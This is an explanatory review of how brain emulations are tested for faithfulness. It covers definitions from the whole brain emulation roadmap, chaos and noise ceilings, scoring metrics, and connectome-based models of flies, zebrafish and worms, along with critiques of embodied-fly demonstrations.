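# Testing whether a brain emulation is faithful to the original brain

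## What must an emulation match to count as faithful?

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, built from a detailed scan and intended to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet emulated a mammal's brain, so the evidence on how to test such a model comes mostly from a millimetre-long worm, the fruit fly and the young zebrafish. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the standard reference. It sets out what an emulation is, how far one could succeed, and which research would have to come first.

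### From a brain to a model

Brains work through cells called neurons, which signal mainly by spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. A spike travels along the neuron to its synapses, the junctions where it makes other neurons more or less likely to spike.

An emulation project would begin by recording neurons in the living animal, often with calcium imaging, which follows many cells at once through a fluorescent signal that lags behind their activity. Researchers then preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph these under an electron microscope. Software and human proofreaders trace the cells from section to section to produce a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. Finally, modellers write equations for the neurons and synapses, adjust the unknown values until the model reproduces the recordings,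 and run it. They hold out some recordings from the fitting and use them only to test the result.

Scanning a brain destroys it, so testers can compare the emulation only with what someone recorded from the brain beforehand. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), researchers have finished connectomes for the worm and the fly, but activity recordings are less complete, covering roughly half the worm's neurons and about 80 percent of the larval zebrafish brain. Datasets that include both wiring and activity from the same individual are very rare.

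### The same outputs from the same causes

In the roadmap's terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outputs, while an emulation reproduces them by reproducing the internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version in their first footnote. The original system has a state x(t), such as the voltage of every neuron at time t, and it evolves and produces outputs by two rules:

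x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))  and  O(t) = g(x(t))

Here I is the input, f is the rule that takes one state to the next, and g is the rule that turns a state into an output. The model has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the original if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance; the footnote also requires the two states to stay close. The simulation is also an emulation if F = f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. The relabelling lets a computer store a voltage as a binary number, or list the neurons in a different order, provided that each state of the original has exactly one counterpart and the counterparts follow one another as the original states do.

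Two calculators can give the same answers while following different internal rules. Suppose one multiplies digit by digit and the other looks up answers in a stored table. They agree on every problem in the table, but the second fails on any problem outside it. A finite set of matching outputs therefore cannot establish that the internal rules match (F = f). A perturbation test gives stronger evidence. The experimenter activates or silences chosen neurons in the animal, does the same in the model, and compares the effects.

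A brain can be described as a network of regions, of cells or of molecules, so an emulation's builders must choose which level to copy. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels. In an informal poll, most of their workshop's participants placed the necessary one somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. This approach assumes scale separation, meaning that at some level, a summary of the finer detail is good enough to predict what happens above it. Sandberg and Bostrom write that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

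### Why spike-by-spike agreement is too much to ask

Chaos makes the strict definition hard to meet. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states move apart exponentially, so any error in measuring the starting state eventually makes the emulation diverge from the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge in the same footnote that even three neurons can form a chaotic system, so the brain is probably "not strictly simulable".

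As an illustration, assume that small differences between the model and the brain grow as e^(10t), with t in seconds. A difference of one part in a million then reaches order one when 10t = ln(1,000,000), after about 1.4 seconds. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely only delays this to about 2.1 seconds. At this rate, no plausible improvement in scanning would keep the model's spikes aligned with the brain's for a minute, even if every equation in the model were right.

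It is less certain how chaotic real brains are. The growth rate in the illustration, 10 per second, is called a Lyapunov exponent, and Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) calculated such exponents for model circuits of the cortex in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*. As they made the model neurons start spikes more abruptly, the largest exponent first rose and then fell, until long, nearly stable stretches alternated with short bursts of intense chaos. *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011) reports that tiny disturbances died out completely in networks of a simpler model neuron. So whether a model is chaotic depends partly on the equations it uses for a single neuron.

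This has an awkward consequence for testing. While the stability of their networks changed drastically, Engelken and colleagues found that the neurons' firing rates and the irregularity of their spikes hardly changed. A model could match both statistics and still respond wrongly to a disturbance. Real cortex does respond to very small ones: in awake mice, as *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* reports, spikes induced in a single neuron quickly evoked widespread responses around it. (Spreading is not yet chaos, which requires that the difference keep growing.)

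Some spike timing can be meaningful even in a chaotic network. *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive* (2012) describes strongly chaotic networks in which single cells still had intermittent periods of precise spike timing. A test can reasonably require accurate timing from an emulation in such periods if the original animal's responses show that they exist.

For the general case, Sandberg and Bostrom use a softer standard. The brain is noisy, but its noise does not prevent meaningful states from evolving. If the model's error is smaller than that noise, a run of the model is "practically indistinguishable from a possible evolution of the original system". The emulation then has to match the range of things the brain might have done. To find that range, an experimenter has to repeat the same stimulus many times and measure how much the responses vary. This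 variation also sets a noise ceiling, the best score that even a perfect model could reach.

The softer standard depends on an accurate estimate of the noise. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) point out in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* that much apparent noise comes from behaviour or brain states that the experimenter failed to track. They recorded from neurons in the touch area of the mouse cortex while controlling for whisker movement. The number of spikes per touch varied less than it would if the spikes occurred at random, and often as little as is theoretically possible. A tester who assumed ordinary random variation for these cells would pass models that are plainly wrong.

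A second weakness is that model error may not behave like noise. Noise partly cancels out because it pushes in all directions, but a wrong parameter can push in the same direction every time. Suppose noise moves a quantity by about one unit per step and the model's error adds a constant tenth of a unit. After 100 steps, each has typically shifted the quantity by about ten units. After 10,000 steps, noise has typically shifted it by about 100 units and the error by 1,000. This drift doesn't build up in quantities that the brain keeps pulling back to a set point, but it can in anything that accumulates, as learned changes in synapses may, and a short test would miss it.

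### The roadmap's levels of success

Sandberg and Bostrom arrange their criteria in levels. The lowest levels (an inventory of parts, a complete scan and a database combining the two) are data rather than working models. Emulation starts at level 3, the "functional brain emulation", which produces a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness. A test at this level would have to show that these states arise from the modelled interactions of the parts, and could use recordings from any healthy member of the species.

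Level 4 requires the model to reproduce the species' full range of behaviour and its full capacity to learn. Testing is much slower at this level because the tester has to follow the model through long periods of adaptation and put it in situations that require new responses. A model with fixed synapses might pass level 3 but would be very unlikely to pass level 4.

Level 5 is the first level that fits the ordinary idea of an emulation, because it is the first that concerns an individual. The emulation must retain most of the memories and skills of the scanned brain, and its activity must be "more similar to the activity of the original brain than any other brain". If the original is an animal, someone who knows that animal should be able to recognise it in the emulation.

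That sentence could describe two different tests. The first requires the emulation to be closer to the original than any other brain is, so that its error is smaller than the natural differences between individuals. The second requires the emulation to be closer to the original than to any other brain, which only makes it identifiable. Suppose a fly's nearest neighbour is one unit away on some measure of distance. An emulation five units from the scanned fly and five and a half from all the others would be identifiable, yet it would resemble the original far less than the nearest neighbour does. An emulation can also pass the first test and fail the second, since one that is 0.9 units from the original might be only 0.5 from the neighbour. An emulation always passes both tests if its error is less than half the distance from the original to its nearest neighbour.

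Either test requires choosing what to measure and measuring comparison animals in the same way. It also needs repeated recordings of the scanned animal, because if a fly's recordings differ from one day to the next as much as they differ from another fly's, the measure has not captured anything individual. A small number of animals can be enough. With five flies, a model containing no individual information would be closest to its own original one time in five by chance, but five such models would all do so only once in 3,125 attempts. Nobody has the data yet. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) lists recording and scanning 5 to 20 individual insects among unfunded projects, at a cost of ten million dollars or more.

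At level 6a, the emulation can fill a particular social role, such as doing a person's job. In the limiting case, it passes a personalised Turing test, in which outsiders who know the person cannot tell whether answers come from the person or the emulation. This is a demanding test of behaviour, but it examines only outputs, so a good enough simulation could pass it.

An emulation reaches level 6b (consciousness) if it has the same kind of experience as the original, and level 6c (identity) if it is a continuation of the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom include these levels for their philosophical interest, but they do not examine any of the three parts of level 6, which they call poorly understood and hard to measure. The obstacle for 6a is mostly practical, since they think it requires no strong metaphysical assumptions, but for 6b and 6c there is no agreed observation that would count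 as a pass.

### Validation, then and now

For validation, the checking of data and models against reality, Sandberg and Bostrom name five targets:

- the scan itself
- its interpretation, meaning the step from images to cells, synapses and their properties
- the neuroscience models, or equations, that describe those parts
- the implementation of the equations in software
- the success of the emulation as a whole

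The order reflects a concern that an error at one stage can cause errors at later stages. If the tracing software misses synapses, a modeller may compensate by making the remaining ones too strong, and testing only the finished emulation would not show where the problem began.

The first milestone in their list is a set of "ground truth models", which are biological cases where researchers know independently how the system works and can check scans, interpretations and simulations against that knowledge. The validation chapter is one page long, compared with fifteen for scanning. The authors note there that neuroscientists mostly test their data by replication or when something unexpected turns up. They also briefly propose a highly detailed "gold standard" model and synthetic brain data generated from a simulated circuit whose wiring and parameters are fully known. The chapter gives no measure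 or pass mark for the emulation as a whole. Elsewhere the authors suggest, in one line, checking whether an animal trained before the scan keeps its trained responses.

Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopted the roadmap's definitions and distinguished a "minimal brain emulation" from a faithful one. A minimal brain emulation includes enough biology to be a candidate, while faithfulness measures how well a model's predictions match a biological reference. The report's website lists the minimum requirements as nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a diversity of cell types, neurons modelled at least as single points, and a time resolution fine enough to capture spikes. A model could meet all of these requirements and still make poor predictions. The minimum is also unsettled, because the report defines "whole brain"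 as 90 percent of the neurons, while the website defines it as 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume.

Zanichelli and colleagues give a language model trained on someone's diary as an example of a simulation. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. They attribute this difference to the diary containing far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. The childhood question works as a test because it puts the model in conditions of a kind that its training did not cover. However, checking the answer requires someone who knows what happened, and a single wrong answer would prove little because people invent memories too.

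The word "faithful" does not have a settled use either. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion to the report he co-wrote, Schons says that no official definition exists. He uses "biologically faithful" to describe how much biological detail a model contains, which is closer to the report's minimum than to its idea of faithfulness. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) use fidelity to mean the correspondence between the emulation and the original person, including the person's weaknesses, so the emulation of someone with dyslexia should be dyslexic. They review dozens of possible tests, from the timing of spikes to memory and card-sorting tasks, and conclude that there is no standard set of tests and that even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient.

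Zanichelli and colleagues similarly judge that the whole field lacks standardised evaluation criteria. The first common benchmarks test how well models predict neural activity, and the authors also want tests of behaviour in a body and of responses to controlled perturbations. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts metrics and benchmarks in its cheapest class of unfunded projects, at around a hundred thousand dollars, so money is not the main obstacle to starting.

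## How closely do current models match recorded neural activity?

Researchers usually score a model by running it under the conditions of a recording they didn't use to fit it, then comparing the predicted activity with the recorded activity. So far, models have done well on a few fly circuits and had modest success forecasting activity in a zebrafish brain, while the worm's wiring has been a poor predictor of how its signals travel. These results come from different kinds of tests, so their scores can't be compared directly.

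### Scoring neurons and circuits

For single neurons, the two common scores are correlation and mean absolute error. Correlation measures whether the predicted and recorded activity rise and fall together, with 1 as a perfect score. It ignores scale, so a model that predicts twice the true activity at every moment still scores 1.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between predicted and recorded activity. It penalises errors of scale, but it can favour a model that predicts no activity. If a neuron is active at a level of 1 in five isolated frames out of 100 and silent in the rest, a model that predicts permanent silence has an error of 0.05. A model that predicts all five bursts at the right size but one frame late captures far more about the neuron, yet it is wrong in ten frames and has an error of 0.10.

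For circuits, Linssen and Koene list measures such as firing rates, the distribution of intervals between spikes, correlations between neurons, synchrony and responses to outside stimuli. They argue that there is no trivial way to compare systems with so many variables, so testers need a battery of measures. For example, two circuits can have the same average firing rates even though neurons fire independently in one and in synchrony in the other. Software alone can cause this kind of error, because simulated neurons may fire in artificial synchrony if the simulation's time steps are too long.

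Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, point out that a model may get individual neurons wrong and still reproduce the variability of the population, or the reverse. They conclude that the right measure depends on what the model is meant to explain. An emulation is meant to reproduce the brain's activity in general, so it has to match both individual neurons and the population. Even then, its circuits could differ from the brain's and still produce the same activity.

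### The noise ceiling

A raw score means little until one knows how well a perfect model would have done. Suppose an experimenter shows an animal the same film many times. In each trial, a neuron's activity is r = s + n. Here s is the response that repeats from trial to trial, with variance S over the course of the film, and n is noise with variance N, unrelated to s. A perfect model predicts s exactly, and its correlation with a single trial is

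Cov(s, s + n) / √(Var(s) × Var(s + n)) = S / √(S(S + N)) = √(S/(S + N))

With S = 1 and N = 3, this ceiling is 0.5, so a model that scores 0.4 has reached 80 percent of the attainable score. If both numbers are squared to compare the shares of variance explained, the figure falls to 64 percent.

Experimenters can estimate the ceiling from the recordings. Two trials share s but have separate noise, so their correlation is S/(S + N), and the ceiling is the square root of that correlation. In the example, two trials would correlate at 0.25.

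Averaging trials raises the ceiling because the noise partly cancels. The average of 12 trials has a noise variance of 3/12 = 0.25, so the ceiling is 0.89. A score of 0.4 against this average is only 45 percent of the ceiling. Mean absolute error has a floor instead of a ceiling. If the noise follows a bell curve with variance N, even a perfect model misses by about 0.8√N on average.

This calculation assumes that the model's only input is the film. A model that also receives the brain's earlier activity can predict some of the variation that the calculation treats as noise, such as the effects of a change in alertness, and may score above the ceiling. Forecasting models therefore need a separate ceiling, which is hard to measure because experimenters cannot return a brain to exactly the same state and record it again.

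### A spiking model of the fly brain

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 127,400 neurons built from the connectome of an adult fruit fly. Each model neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and resets. Each spike raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons that the spiking neuron connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The connectome supplies the synapse counts, and a separate prediction of each neuron's neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The only free parameter is the strength of a single synapse. Apart from their connections and neurotransmitters, the neurons are identical, and they stay silent until stimulated.

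The main test concerned feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through. In the model, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis. This happened in every run with the real connection strengths but in only one of 100 runs with randomly shuffled strengths, so the result depended on the fly's particular wiring.

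Shiu and colleagues then ran a perturbation test on 106 types of neuron from the feeding region. They activated each type with light in living flies and watched whether the proboscis moved. In the model, they activated the same types at 50 spikes per second and checked whether MN9 fired.

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 types | 1 type |
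| Model predicted no movement | 4 types | 91 types |

The model correctly predicted whether neurons move the proboscis for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. Most of the types don't move it, so a model that always predicted no movement would have been right about 92 of them, or 87 percent. A more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do cause movement, with one false alarm. The number of correct predictions also depends on how strongly the researchers drive the model neurons. At 200 spikes per second, there were five more false alarms.

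The often quoted 91 percent is the share of correct predictions among all 164 that the team could check, including those from this screen. Without the screen, the figure is 84 percent, or about 49 of 58 if each screened type counts as one prediction. Most of the predictions described in the paper are yes-or-no, such as whether a neuron responds to water or whether silencing it reduces feeding. The authors warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. The 91 percent therefore doesn't measure how similar the model's activity is to a fly's, and it isn't a correlation of 0.91.

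Some of the correct predictions were surprising, which makes them better evidence. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding without fully blocking the response to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of sensory neurons connect to the same downstream neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. From these counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate it. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would activate it strongly, and calcium imaging confirmed this.

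The model handles circuits badly if they depend on releasing neurons from constant inhibition, because inhibiting a neuron that is already silent changes nothing. It also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act beyond the synapse and that the model leaves out. Since the wiring came from one fly and the responses from others, the tests concern what is typical of the species and couldn't show whether the model resembles the scanned fly more than any other.

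*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen et al., 2024) describes a network model of 64 cell types. The model's wiring was fixed, and training adjusted 734 unknown properties of neurons and synapses until the network could detect visual motion. The training used no recorded neural activity, but the network's responses agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

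### Forecasting a zebrafish brain

The largest common benchmark, *ZAPBench*, requires much more detailed predictions than the fly model made. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in a six-day-old zebrafish for two hours while the fish saw nine kinds of visual display, including drifting stripes, flashes and darkness. The microscope captured one frame of the brain about every 0.9 seconds. A model receives either 4 or 256 past frames and must forecast every neuron's activity in each of the next 32 frames, which span about half a minute. The score is the mean absolute error.

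For eight of the displays, modellers use 70 percent of the recording for training, 10 percent for choosing between models and 20 percent for testing. They hold out the ninth display entirely to test the models under new conditions.

Lueckmann and colleagues compared the models with two simple baselines. One repeats each neuron's recent average. The other predicts each neuron's average response at the same point in earlier showings of the display. Most models beat the baselines overall. But when they had only four past frames to forecast activity half a minute ahead, fewer than half of the runs (53 of 120) beat the second baseline, which relies on what the fish was seeing rather than on its recent brain activity.

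The best of the original short-context models was a U-Net, a neural network that works on video of the whole brain instead of a separate trace for each neuron. Its average error for the next frame was 0.0182, or about 1.8 percent of a neuron's baseline brightness. AI systems that write and repeatedly revise forecasting programs have since matched or beaten it. The system in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) reached 0.0176, about 3 percent lower. Another, described in *Aster* (Bicker, 2026), equalled the U-Net's 0.0182 with less than 1/190 of the computing power.

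These scores cover only the next 0.9 seconds. The fluorescent signal changes slowly, so much of the next frame is already visible in the current one. The noise ceiling is also unknown, as Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody can tell whether the 3 percent improvement closed most of the remaining gap or hardly any of it.

Even a low error would not make these models emulations. Among the models that worked on separate traces, those that forecast each neuron's activity only from its own past did about as well as one that combined information across neurons. Neurons in a brain drive one another, so a model that leaves out every connection misrepresents what causes the activity, even if it predicts that activity accurately. Aygün and colleagues distinguish optimising a predictive model from making a scientific discovery, which they say requires reasoning about causal mechanisms.

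On the held-out display, the U-Net kept its advantage for the next frame but lost it further ahead. A model called TiDE did badly because it relied on information about the display and hadn't been trained on this one. Errors also tended to be higher in some parts of the brain, including the pallium, which probably has a role in learning and memory. Errors there would be especially bad for an emulation, although absolute errors also tend to be larger wherever neurons are more active.

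Adding the connectome could show whether the right connections improve the forecasts. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a project with Harvard and Google, offers researchers a draft wiring diagram of about 140,000 neurons from a six-day-old zebrafish and recordings of the same animal's activity. Google Research's *Open datasets* dates the draft to 2026 and calls it the first complete connectome of a vertebrate. The fish is almost certainly the one in the benchmark, because Lueckmann and colleagues, who belong to the same collaboration, wrote that cost had limited them to imaging both activity and wiring in a single fish, and the tasks in Chen's *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain* (2026) match the benchmark's.

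The connectome has not yet changed the benchmark's results. Proofreading continues, and laboratories that accept early access must agree not to submit papers using the data before December 2027. When scores using the connectome appear, the shuffled-connection control from the fly model would be useful. If shuffled connections improve a forecast as much as the real ones, the specific wiring has not contributed to the improvement.

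### Stimulating the worm's neurons

Models have also had some success forecasting neural activity in the worm. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings from 284 worms, trained neural networks on the first half of each recording and tested them on the second. The networks predicted activity reasonably well for up to about 20 seconds. But both halves came from the same animals, so the test provides little evidence about how well the networks would predict activity in new worms. Passive recordings also cannot show which neuron drives which.

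Randi and colleagues (2023) measured that directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They activated neurons in the worm's head with light, one at a time, and used calcium imaging to see which others responded. The resulting atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, making this a much larger perturbation test than the fly screen. Signals often travelled differently than models based on the worm's anatomy had predicted, and the atlas predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than those models did.

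One reason is that neurons also communicate outside their synapses, by releasing neuropeptides that can reach cells the neurons aren't directly connected to. Zanichelli and colleagues report that many fast effects in the atlas depend on the vesicles that release neuropeptides, which biologists had long thought of as a slow background influence. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have matched 461 pairs of peptides and receptors. An electron microscope image of the wiring does not show which of these signals pass between which cells, so a model could include every neuron and synapse and still send signals to the wrong places.

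Wiring predicted much more in the fly than in the worm. Part of the difference may be biological, since most worm neurons are thought to use graded signals instead of spikes. The tests were also very different. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether a neuron affects a known output in two well-studied circuits that run fairly directly from sensation to movement, while the worm atlas covers thousands of arbitrary pairs of neurons, many of which have no direct connection. Shiu and colleagues cite the worm results as consistent with their own model's limits, and expect the model to do poorly wherever signalling outside synapses is extensive. Its success in feeding and grooming is therefore weak evidence about how well it models the rest of the fly's brain.

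Later worm models have not settled the matter. BAAIWorm (2024), which combines a detailed neural model with a simulated body, reproduces the worm's zigzag crawling. Like the results from fly models in virtual bodies, this is a result about behaviour, and a model might crawl correctly without sending signals between the right neurons. A more direct test would be to repeat the atlas's stimulations in the model, one neuron at a time.

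### What the recordings leave out

Even a perfect score would cover only the neurons the microscope recorded. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The zebrafish benchmark may fall well short of even the 80 percent coverage mentioned earlier. If the benchmark used the fish with the draft connectome, its 71,721 recorded neurons are only about half of the 140,000 in the wiring diagram. The microscope could not reach some cells on the underside of the brain. Unrecorded neurons can still drive the recorded ones, so a modeller has to guess their activity, and errors from a wrong guess look the same as errors from a wrong connection.

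Calcium imaging is also slow. It typically takes between 1 and 30 frames per second, too few to catch individual spikes in many types of neuron. In the benchmark, the scan rate is about a hundred times lower than the highest firing rates known in zebrafish, and the team used a particularly slow version of the fluorescent protein. Ten spikes in a quick burst and ten spread over half a second could look nearly identical. Testers therefore can't use such recordings to check the intervals between spikes, one of the basic measures on Linssen and Koene's list. Electrodes can time spikes precisely, but they record at most a few thousand neurons at once.

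The recordings also cover a narrow range of conditions. The benchmark fish was paralysed and held in place, and its "swimming" consisted of nerve signals to the tail. Worms have been recorded while moving freely, but one of the largest datasets has only 16 minutes per animal, at fewer than two frames per second.

Wiring and activity rarely come from the same individual, so researchers have to compare the worm atlas with connectomes of other worms, and even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses. Some of the mismatch between wiring and signals may therefore reflect differences between animals. The new zebrafish dataset avoids this problem, but it covers only one fish, and Lueckmann and colleagues expect models trained on it to be less accurate for others. With data from a single animal, researchers can't tell how much of a model's accuracy is specific to that fish and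 how much would apply to zebrafish in general.

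## Can behaviour show that an emulation is faithful?

Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful if it produces the same outward behaviour and results as the original. Testers can observe behaviour without recording any neurons. Behaviour also depends on parts of the brain that no microscope has recorded, so a behavioural test may catch errors that a comparison with calcium imaging would miss. However, very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, especially if the model's builders have trained part of it to behave that way.

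### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, built a deliberately absurd example. They joined a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fruit fly, and the fly walked realistically. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring cannot be where the skill came from. The model runs in a loop:

1. The simulated body sends sensory signals to the worm network.
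2. The network's 302 neurons respond through connections that never change.
3. A decoder, which is an ordinary artificial neural network, turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs.
4. A physics simulator moves the legs, which changes the sensory signals.

Training adjusted only the decoder. A reinforcement learning algorithm rewarded movements that resembled those of real flies until the decoder produced them reliably. The decoder therefore stored information about how flies walk, which came from recordings of real flies.

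The worm network only had to supply signals varied enough for the decoder to use. Brunton and colleagues compare this to reservoir computing, a technique in which a fixed network, often a random one, turns its input into many different signals, and training adjusts only how the output combines them. As an illustration, suppose two of the worm's neurons oscillate at the fly's stepping rate, a quarter of a cycle apart. A decoder can give any leg a rhythm of any size A and timing φ by mixing the two:

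A sin(ωt + φ) = (A cos φ) × sin(ωt) + (A sin φ) × cos(ωt)

Training only has to find the two numbers in brackets for each leg. It makes no difference which animal the neurons came from.

The three reviewers at the journal eLife thought the warning important but had reservations about the evidence. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would have done equally well, but they didn't test one. One reviewer asked for that control, and for versions with shuffled wiring or some other simple system in place of the worm. Two reviewers noted that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the worm's circuits may have contributed a useful rhythm after all. One of them suspected that the method would work less well for behaviour such as visual navigation, and asked how the team could have recognised a meaningless model if they had used a fly's brain and connected it sensibly.

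One test is to replace the brain with something that shouldn't work. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory recommends this control in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran it on a trained controller built from the fly connectome in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. They trained four networks the same way and measured how far each simulated fly strayed from its intended heading while walking at 3 centimetres per second.

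| Network | Error, straight path | Error, fastest turn |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.6° | 8.3° |
| Connectome with shuffled connections | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Ordinary artificial network | 7.2° | 13.9° |
| Random network | 11.3° | 125.4° |

The real wiring helped, especially in fast turns. But on a straight path, the errors of three of the four networks were within about two degrees of each other, and someone watching a video would struggle to tell which network had the real wiring.

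The model also walked well despite a probable mistake. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as exciting other neurons, whereas Shiu and colleagues had treated it as inhibitory in their fly model, in line with measurements from the fly's smell pathway. Jin and colleagues' network still steered better than all the controls, and so did a version without any connection strengths.

### The Eon fly and the game-playing flies

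Brunton and colleagues published their work in response to a video that Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released in March 2026. In the video, a simulated fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, and eats. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly, and the claim reached millions of people.

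Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes a much smaller claim. The brain is mainly the model by Shiu and colleagues. Every 15 milliseconds, software converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, runs the brain model and reads a few of its output neurons. Two types of neuron control steering, another sets the forward speed, and MN9, the motor neuron from the feeding tests, triggers eating. Controllers already trained to imitate real flies then move the body. Eon Systems compares the output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake.

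Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body, and they describe such choices as somewhat arbitrary. (The Transmitter reported that they connected the brain to the body with deep reinforcement learning, which doesn't match the company's account.) The engineers call the visual activity "decorative" because it has little influence on what the simulated fly does. The model largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and the model uses only a handful.

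The video is therefore poor evidence about the brain model. Carboncopies Foundation, where Linssen and Koene work, points out that a body with built-in balance and walking can turn noisy signals into plausible steps. If the virtual world also offers only one sensible action at a time, a viewer can't tell whether the brain model is choosing between actions. The connectome does affect some of the fly's behaviour, such as feeding when it tastes sugar, but Shiu and colleagues had already shown this without a body. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

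In September 2026, after the release of a connectome covering a male fly's brain and nerve cord, programmers gave more demonstrations by connecting it to video games. Gizmodo (2026) described a version of the shooting game Doom in which each frame stimulated sensory neurons, neural activity operated the controls, and damage to the player activated two dopamine neurons as a learning signal. In another project, the simulated brain controlled Super Mario, who jumped about and kept bumping into walls.

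In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find, most of which did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One was a fly that played Beat Saber, a game about slicing blocks in time to music. Its maker said that it had overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. The fly also made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as Brunton and colleagues had done on purpose, and Mineault writes that in those cases "the connectome is beside the point".

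Trying a second track was a simple test under new conditions, and it showed that the simulated fly had memorised the first. Passing the test would still not have shown that the model was faithful. Real flies don't play Beat Saber, so there is no original performance to compare with, and a faithful emulation of a fly might play very badly.

### A connectome that nobody trained

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a model of 172,433 spiking neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly and put it in a simulated body. They did not train the model, and kept every parameter at the value Shiu and colleagues had published. Two fixed, hand-written rules connect the brain to the body. One converts odours and approaching objects into the firing of sensory neurons. The other converts the firing of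 leg motor neurons into step size, and adjusts the steps on one side to make the fly turn.

Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas containing 32 odour sources in total, most of them behind walls. The flies differed in their random input and starting conditions.

| Condition | Average number of sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.5 |
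| Random walk at the same speed | 2.2 |

The mushroom body is the fly's centre for learning about odours. The shuffled networks kept each neuron's number of connections and its excitatory or inhibitory effect, so neither can explain the success of the real wiring. In another control, the team turned each fly's starting direction by 30 degrees and replayed its earlier leg commands regardless of what it sensed. These flies reached 2 percent of the sources in an arena, compared with 94 percent for flies that could react, so the model was responding to its surroundings, unlike the Beat Saber player.

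This answers the main objection that the sphinx raises. There was no trained decoder to supply the skill, and the same two rules mostly failed when the wiring was wrong. But the rules supplied part of the skill themselves. The software works out which way to turn directly from the difference in odour between the two sides of the head. The network contributes one number to this decision, v, which is the balance between output neurons of the mushroom body that promote approach and those that promote avoidance. When v is positive, the fly turns towards the odour because the legs on that side take smaller steps. Their size is multiplied by

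1 − 0.8 × |e| × v

where |e| runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the difference in odour. The multiplier can't fall below 0.3. With a large difference (|e| = 1) and the real wiring's average v of 1.41, it reaches that limit and the fly turns sharply. With the shuffled wiring's average of 0.11, it is 0.91 and the fly hardly turns.

To see how much depended on this number, Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body and fixed v at 1.44. In an arena with three odour sources, flies without a mushroom body reached none, but with v fixed they reached all three, so a constant had replaced the mushroom body's 4,608 neurons. Flies with shuffled wiring and the same constant reached 2.55 sources on average. Finding the odours is therefore good evidence that the real wiring produces a large positive v, but weak evidence about most of the other things the brain does.

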